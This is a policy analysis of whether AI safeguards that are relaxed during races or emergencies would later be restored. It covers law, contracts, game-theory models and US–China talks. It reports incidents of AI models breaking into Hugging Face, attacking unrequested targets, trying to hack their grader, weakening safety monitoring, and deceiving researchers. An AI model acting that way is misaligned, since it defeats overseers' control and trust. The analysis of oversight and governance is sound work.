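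Events later in 2026 weaken the claim that no company can slow down alone. During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest planned run on hold, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company also required continuous monitoring of its most capable training runs, which takes about 20 percent more computing power. In *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), eWeek calls these "emergency safeguards" and asks whether the next framework will make them permanent. But in November OpenAI called for shared rules because a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

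In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached "Critical" capability, the highest level. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave the company's Astra model that rating for hacking ability, while the 2025 framework was still in use. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its new practices. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards in the meantime, but missing the update had no formal consequence.

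OpenAI had earlier loosened a safeguard for reasons unrelated to rivals. In April 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, which made testing for that ability voluntary instead of compulsory, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and called for solutions across society.

A framework can also weaken if it loses the people who apply it. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

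### Terms in government contracts

Under the standard terms for federal purchases of commercial products, both sides must agree in writing to change a contract, but they need no emergency or stated reason. The government can also end the contract whenever it chooses, which gives a large customer considerable power to demand a change, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Once a safeguard is no longer in the contract, only the general law limits the customer, and earlier terms do not return when the contract ends.

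Developers also relax safeguards for customers they trust. Anthropic, for example, exempts some vetted users from the filters that block dangerous requests. An officer at the company reviews major contracts for consistency with its scaling policy, but that policy covers catastrophic risks, while Anthropic's limits on surveillance are in its usage policy.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes part of this voluntary system mandatory. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027, but with a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require independent annual audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois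 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

SB 53 largely lets companies decide what goes in their safety frameworks. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Companies also write compliance documents that are separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. Loosening a voluntary policy therefore breaks the law only if the compliance document contains the same commitment.

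A legislature can amend these laws at any time, but a governor can act faster. California's governor may suspend regulatory statutes during a state of emergency if obeying them would hinder the response, and New York's may suspend laws for up to 30 days at a time. In both states, the suspended law applies again when the suspension ends. These powers exist for disasters and attacks, so they would be a poor fit for a long technological rivalry with China.

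SB 53 has a wider gap because it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. A federal agency could therefore use a contract to override a duty under the California law, without declaring an emergency.

### Proposals to override state laws or limit lawsuits

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Unlike an override with no expiry date, the provision would have let states enforce those laws again afterward. Supporters argued that fifty sets of state rules would hold American companies back in the competition with China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision.

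That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a bill to override many of them. The order described the United States as racing adversaries for supremacy in AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the companies still have to obey SB 53.

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations, renewable for up to ten years in total. Cruz also presented it as a way to stay ahead of China. The waived rule would apply again once the waiver ended, but by then a company could have spent ten years building its business around the waiver, as firms do with policies in Coate and Morris's model.

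Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, proposed in June 2025, would shield developers from many lawsuits over errors by AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, provided the developers publish specified information about their models. The main argument for it was legal uncertainty, not war. Unlike Price-Anderson, it offered no fund to pay the people harmed.

### The EU's temporary and permanent exceptions

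The EU's AI Act requires checks, known as conformity assessments, before a company sells a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants. Under Article 46, a national authority can allow a particular system to be used before its assessment is complete, but only to protect public security, people's life and health, the environment, or key industrial assets or infrastructure. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the act's substantive requirements, and it must inform the Commission and the other member states, which can object. The permission lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues.

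In urgent cases, police or civil protection agencies can start using an AI system and request permission afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results, which is a clearer default than most emergency measures have.

Article 46 has had little effect so far because most of the duties it relaxes have not begun. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. They did so mainly because technical standards were not ready and businesses wanted simpler rules. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin then unless the EU postpones them again.

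The article also does not cover the act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025. Many developers meet those duties by following a voluntary code of practice. According to METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the code commits its signatories to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. A signatory would therefore have trouble justifying a weak framework by pointing to a careless competitor.

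The act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. This exclusion applies even in peacetime and has no end date. If someone puts such a system to civilian use, the act applies to that use.

### Rules for the US government's own AI

In April 2025 the White House budget office set minimum practices for federal AI that significantly affects people's rights or safety, including testing before use, monitoring and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system by finding in writing that following it would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days. The waiver has no fixed end date and lasts until the officer revokes it, which the officer can do at any time.

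These rules exclude national security systems. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapon designs before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive that review for urgent military need, but lawyers must still examine the weapon. A weapon with a waiver can stay in service, but the next weapon still needs a review.

Hegseth went further in a January 2026 memo on military AI. He called for a wartime approach to obstacles such as testing and certification rules, and let officials waive requirements not set by statute. He wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully do what its makers intend. The memo is a clear case of an official citing military competition as a reason to accept weaker AI safeguards. It presents speed as the normal way of working and sets no date or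 event after which the old requirements would return.

### Which safeguards have a legal default

| Safeguard | Who can relax it | Ground allowed or reason given | For how long | Does the old rule return by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' frameworks | The company | Careless rivals; a changed view of a risk | No limit | No |
| Contract terms | Both parties | None needed; the Pentagon cited military need | The contract's term | No |
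| State AI laws | Governor | Disaster or attack | Until the emergency ends, or 30 days at a time in New York | Yes |
| State AI laws | Congress, by overriding them | Competition with China; conflicting state rules | Whatever Congress chooses | Only if the override has an expiry date |
| EU checks on high-risk AI | National authority | Public security, health, environment, key assets | A limited period | Yes |
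| EU rules for military AI | Nobody needs to | Permanent exclusion | Permanent | No |
| US civilian agencies' minimum practices | The agency's chief AI officer | Greater overall risk; harm to critical operations | No fixed term | No, the officer must revoke the waiver |
| Senior review of US autonomous weapons | Deputy secretary of defense | Urgent military need | One weapon at a time | For the next weapon only |
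| Pentagon testing rules not set by statute | Pentagon officials | Speed in military competition | No fixed term | No |

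## Would relaxed AI safeguards be restored?

No law would automatically restore most AI safeguards after an emergency, so somebody would have to decide to bring them back. No government has relaxed AI safeguards in a declared emergency that has since ended. The evidence therefore comes from older exemptions, mathematical models of competition, and the events of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic tightened some safeguards during war with Iran and rivalry with China.

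Suppose the United States and China come close to war over Taiwan. The president asks the frontier developers to skip their tests for dangerous hacking ability so the military can get each new model three months sooner. The developers agree, everyone calls the change temporary, and the crisis passes after two years.

### What would stand in the way

The British unions that gave up their workshop rules in 1915 could demand them back once the armistice came. The end of a Taiwan crisis would be a weaker signal to restore AI safeguards, because developers could still cite the continuing competition to build better models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials in such a race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Officials who accepted that much risk would probably not treat a skipped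 hacking test as urgent.

The developers would also have no binding rule to return to. Their tests come from company frameworks, which each company can rewrite, and from an accord that President Trump and the leaders of major AI companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. The companies promised internal monitoring, external reviews and board oversight, but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A company could stop its external reviews in a crisis without asking for a waiver, so there would be no expiry date after which it had to resume them.

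Meanwhile, people would come to rely on the faster schedule, as firms do with any policy they invest in. If a developer releases a model every four months and the tests add three, the first release after the tests return would come seven months after the last one. Military units would have to wait, and a rival that had not restored its tests could pull ahead during the delay. The Pentagon wanted to remove Claude, but the removal still ran past its deadline because several systems depended on the model.

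After two years without tests, the people who ran them would probably have moved to other jobs. Testers would also lack a basis for comparison, since they judge a new model partly by how it differs from the last one. They could not easily tell whether a worrying result was new or would also have shown up in the previous six models.

Safeguards designed for older AI models may not work on newer ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei writes that the models of 2023 could not act as agents in any coherent way, and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the system that graded their work. If a government had suspended the safeguards of 2023 and restored them unchanged in 2026, they would have been designed for much less capable models, even if the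 suspension had ended exactly on schedule.

Emergencies can also bring in new uses of AI. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that when tools such as contact-tracing apps and expanded predictive policing outlast a crisis, they make emergency powers a routine part of government. It recommends sunset clauses that automatically shut such systems down and independent boards that can revoke their approval. These remedies suit systems that an agency can switch off, but they would do less for a skipped safety test, because the model would already be in use.

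AI systems could hinder a return to stricter monitoring. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### What would help

The British government had records of more than 30,000 departures from workshop rules when it set out to reverse them in 1919. Restoring tests for the most capable AI models would involve perhaps a dozen companies, because few others have the computing power and staff to build them. A government could bring all the American ones together in one meeting, as happened in September 2026.

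Most of these companies also run their models on computers they control and serve customers over the internet. A developer that had switched off a filter for dangerous requests could switch it on again for every user at once, whereas a labor ministry would have to send an inspector to every press. Developers also replace a hosted model within a year or two, while a press may run without its interlock for thirty years. A model that skipped its tests would soon drop out of use, and the developer would only have to test its successors.

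Some companies that a safeguard restricts may even want it restored. Common rules can protect large developers from smaller competitors, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that critics of a coordinated slowdown warn that government intervention could mainly benefit the incumbents. If the critics are right, the usual imbalance between organized firms that favor an exemption and scattered victims who oppose it would be weaker for AI than it was for munitions plants. The restored rules might then be the ones that suit the incumbents best.

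The strongest reason for optimism is how companies reacted to incidents in 2026. An accident at a chemical plant, for example, rarely leads the plant's competitors to ask for stricter rules. But after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Amodei argued that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also agreed that development needed to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh list Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk as supporters too.

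In late September OpenAI also gave up a product, confirming that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, the ability that competition rewards most.

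OpenAI gave up less than it seems by delaying the model. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before, so it still had new products to sell, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Delaying one model by a few weeks in peacetime does not show that the company would do the same while the Pentagon was asking for the model.

In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organizations because of its hacking ability, and those organizations used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In June, Anthropic offered a model of the same class to the public, with new safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The company relaxed an access limit only after it had new safeguards in place, whereas officials who grant an emergency exemption usually remove the protection first and look for a replacement later.

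The closest thing to a restoration also involves Anthropic, which in February 2026 had dropped its promise not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In September, Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access that employees have. He reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the evaluators had started work, and he proposed laws to limit how fast AI could improve itself. Anthropic did not bring back the old promise, and Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. But seven months after loosening its policy because of competition, the company was adopting stricter practices even though the competition continued.

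### Two developers and one safeguard

Developers who hesitate to restore a safeguard will usually say that a rival has not restored its own. To see when that is a good reason, suppose two developers have both dropped a safeguard and each must decide whether to restore it. The numbers represent what each outcome is worth to each developer, counting profits and the risk of a disaster that would hurt both.

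| | B has the safeguard | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A has the safeguard | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 3 |
| A does not | A gets 3, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

When neither developer has the safeguard, each gets 2. A developer that restored it alone would get 1, because it would bear the burden of the safeguard while its rival's model stayed dangerous, so neither wants to go first. When both have the safeguard, each gets 4, and a developer that dropped it alone would get 3. Both situations are therefore stable, even though each developer would be better off if both had the safeguard.

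Each developer's better choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to restore the safeguard. If A believes there is a 60 percent chance that B will restore it, restoring is worth 2.8 to A on average and waiting is worth 2.6. If the chance is 40 percent, restoring is worth 2.2 and waiting 2.4. The two choices are worth the same at 50 percent. A joint announcement with a common date could be enough to raise both developers' estimates above that point, without anyone forcing them to act. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, and *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, uses it to represent the adoption of safe practices.

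Being the only developer without the safeguard might be worth 5 instead of 3, for example if the military gives its largest contract to whoever delivers first. Restoring the safeguard would then lower a developer's payoff by 1 whatever its rival does, so the only stable outcome is for both to leave it relaxed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which *GT-HarmBench* uses to model capability races. Announcing a plan to restore the safeguard would achieve nothing, since each developer would do best to make the announcement and then leave the safeguard relaxed.

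A law could change the result by fining any developer without the safeguard an amount worth 2. A developer without it would then get 3 instead of 5 if its rival had the safeguard, and 0 instead of 2 if its rival did not. With the safeguard, it would get 4 and 1 in those two cases, so it would do better to have the safeguard whatever its rival did.

A frightening incident can have a similar effect. Suppose it convinces both developers that carrying on without the safeguard is worth only 0.5 to each of them. Either one would then do better to restore it alone, which is worth 1. In the original game the rival would follow, because restoring it too is worth 4 and holding out is worth only 3. If holding out alone is worth 5, however, the rival will not follow, and it will benefit from the first developer's caution.

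Repeating the choice helps keep a safeguard in place once both developers have restored it. Suppose they face the choice every month, with the holdout's payoff at 5, and each would respond to a breach by dropping the safeguard for good. A developer that cheats gains 1 a month until the other notices and loses 2 a month from then on. If it values each month 10 percent less than the month before, it benefits from cheating only if it can hide the breach for at least eleven months. The threat of retaliation would not, however, get the developers to restore the safeguard in the first place.

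### When slowing down is stable

Fudenberg and Koh analyzed a richer version of this problem, in which two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the more advanced firm's model gets ahead of safety research, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Firms can race or pace themselves by staying level with safety research.

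Their result depends on how large the risk is compared with the gain from racing. Suppose that racing raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 40 percent a year, that a rival's racing lowers them at a rate of 20 percent, and that safety research moves at half the top speed of development. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever models are ahead of safety, their formulas give these results:

- Below a risk of 10 percent a year, pacing cannot last.
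- Between 10 and 20 percent, both racing and pacing are stable, as in the game with a payoff of 3.
- Above 20 percent, pacing is stable and racing is not.

In the model, firms would race even with a 9 percent yearly risk of a disaster that destroyed them both. But the model counts only the firms' lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the harm to everyone else would be easier to slow down.

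In the model, a temporary exemption could also do lasting harm. If two years of skipped tests and scattered teams halved the pace of safety research, the boundaries would rise from 10 and 20 percent to 15 and 30 percent. A risk of 12 percent a year could have sustained pacing before the crisis but not after it. When models are far ahead of safety research, even firms that would otherwise pace themselves prefer to race, because waiting for the research to catch up would mean losing too much growth and bearing the risk in the meantime. A long relaxation could therefore take developers past the point where they would slow down voluntarily.

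Secrecy makes pacing harder. Firms often use a new model internally before they release it, so a rival may not find out about a breakthrough until months later. The longer this lag, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts. At some risk levels, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening it by placing evaluators inside the companies. Amodei's commitment therefore matters more than its modest wording suggests, but only if the other developers make the same commitment and the evaluators can report what they see.

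### Could the US–China talks coordinate a return?

If rivalry with China was the reason for relaxing American safeguards, an agreement with China would be the most natural way to restore them. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. At the White House on September 24, President Xi urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

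The United States and China agreed to hold further talks, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their announcements, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one uses "AI".

Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that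 Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety on November 19 but did not settle what superintelligence means. It also reports that the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced chips to China just before they met.

In the game with a payoff of 3, each side needs good reason to think the other will act at the same time. Exchanging testing practices might help by giving both countries a similar idea of what a proper test is, but it would not show either country whether the other's developers had run one. The warning channel would carry news of accidents, not of suspended safeguards. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements left unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. Washington also could not promise that American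 companies would bring their tests back, because the accord they signed is voluntary.

Talks would do even less if the payoff were 5. The two governments would need a way to check each other's developers and a penalty both sides believed in, and they have announced neither.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the rivalry resembles the easier game. It models two states that can either pause or race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. The model assumes that a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both. It treats the harm from that catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

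For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt about what it takes to build the technology, their formulas imply the following:

| How bad catastrophe is, compared with how good winning is | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 times | Both race or both pause |
| More than 8.9 times | Both pause |

Diplomacy matters most in the middle row, where each state would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control has risen since 2023, judging by expert statements, opinion polls and new government institutes. The incidents of 2026 have probably raised it further. But Roussel and colleagues also find that states race more readily when they are more certain about how to build the technology. Doubling the uncertainty in the formulas makes a mutual pause possible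 once catastrophe is 0.8 times as bad as winning is good. Rapid progress could therefore make leaders both more afraid of losing control and more confident that they can win.

The model also casts doubt on combining talks with export controls. Suppose both states think catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. If they are evenly matched, they could agree to pause. If one has a lead large enough to give it an 88 percent chance of winning when both follow the same policy, it will pause whatever the other does, but the trailing state will race, because it can catch up only if the leader is cautious. Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". The reply to this objection is that the United States can slow down only if it has a lead. In the model the leader does slow down, but the other state still races.

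Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single actor that decides once, but a relaxed safeguard would be reconsidered many times, under different presidents and with companies lobbying on both sides. Their numbers are best read as showing the direction of each factor's effect. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) described a similar mixture of shared risk and looming competition.

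As of early December 2026, the talks have given the two governments a place to coordinate a return to stricter safeguards. The governments have not agreed on which safeguards to restore, when to do it or how to check that it has been done.

### A hosted model, published weights and a classified system

The answer also depends on what developers did with the models while the safeguards were relaxed.

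| | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Classified military deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can restore the safeguard | The developer | Nobody, for copies already published | The Pentagon, with its supplier |
| How quickly | Days for a filter, months for skipped tests | Only in later versions | Months, if other systems depend on the model |
| Who would notice if it did not return | Users, rivals and outside testers | Anyone who runs a copy | A few people with security clearances |
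| Main obstacle | Rivals that have not restored theirs | Copies that remain in use | Secrecy, and a customer that prefers fewer limits |

Restoring a filter on a hosted model is technically easy, but the decision is hard because it will annoy some customers, who may move to a rival without one. The two-developer game applies most directly here, and an incident, an agreed date or a law could lead both developers to restore their filters. Restoration seems most likely in this case.

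If a model's weights are public, the developer's later willingness to restore safeguards matters much less. Suppose a developer published a model without its usual protections during the crisis, and people made 50,000 copies. If 99 percent of the copies were deleted on request, 500 would remain, and a criminal group needs only one. Governments could make websites remove the file, which would stop casual users but not determined ones. How much this matters depends on the danger. An old hacking model becomes less useful as companies use newer models to repair their software, but instructions for making a pathogen stay useful for as long as the pathogen is dangerous. An official deciding what to relax in a crisis would therefore do well to treat the publication of weights as permanent, even if the emergency order is temporary.

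A classified deployment is easier to change in one respect, since the defense secretary can restore a testing rule with a memo, just as Hegseth relaxed such rules with one. The Pentagon also has its own reasons to restore some safeguards. A model that misidentifies targets can kill American soldiers, so reliability tests would probably return once commanders had seen enough failures. Limits on surveillance, however, protect people outside the military, who would not know that the limits had been removed. COVID-19 waivers were more likely to end when they endangered people other than those who benefited, but in those cases the old rule was usually the legal default and the danger was public, and neither is true here.

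The history of the nuclear weapons plants suggests that secrecy is the more serious problem. Outside control grew at Oak Ridge and Fernald after the pollution became public, but the workers at Groom Lake, where the evidence stayed secret, lost their case. The talks with China would not make up for secrecy. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* says that before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Such an exchange would not let outsiders check how the Pentagon used a classified system.

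### What should change each side's mind

The view that relaxed safeguards stay relaxed would be weaker if a developer or an agency suspended a named safeguard because of a crisis, stated when it would return, and restored it on that date before its rivals did. One such case would count for more than several shelved models, because it would show someone making the decision that pessimists think nobody will make. A federal law that required pre-release testing and limited any waiver to a fixed term would also be good evidence, because it would make testing the legal default.

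If an accident as serious as the Hugging Face break-in happened during a military crisis and no developer tightened its safeguards, that would be a reason to doubt that incidents bring safeguards back. In 2026 the companies could slow down after an incident without seeming to let down an army in the field. It would be worse still if a developer gave the military a model it had judged too deceptive to sell to the public, because no outsider could see how the model behaved.

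Both sides could also learn more about whether the holdout's payoff is closer to 3 or 5 from how large customers respond when a developer withholds a model for safety reasons. If customers wait, safeguards hurt competitiveness less than developers claim, and a common date might be enough to restore the safeguards. If customers leave within weeks, announcements will not work without penalties. Developers have this information in their sales records but little reason to publish it.
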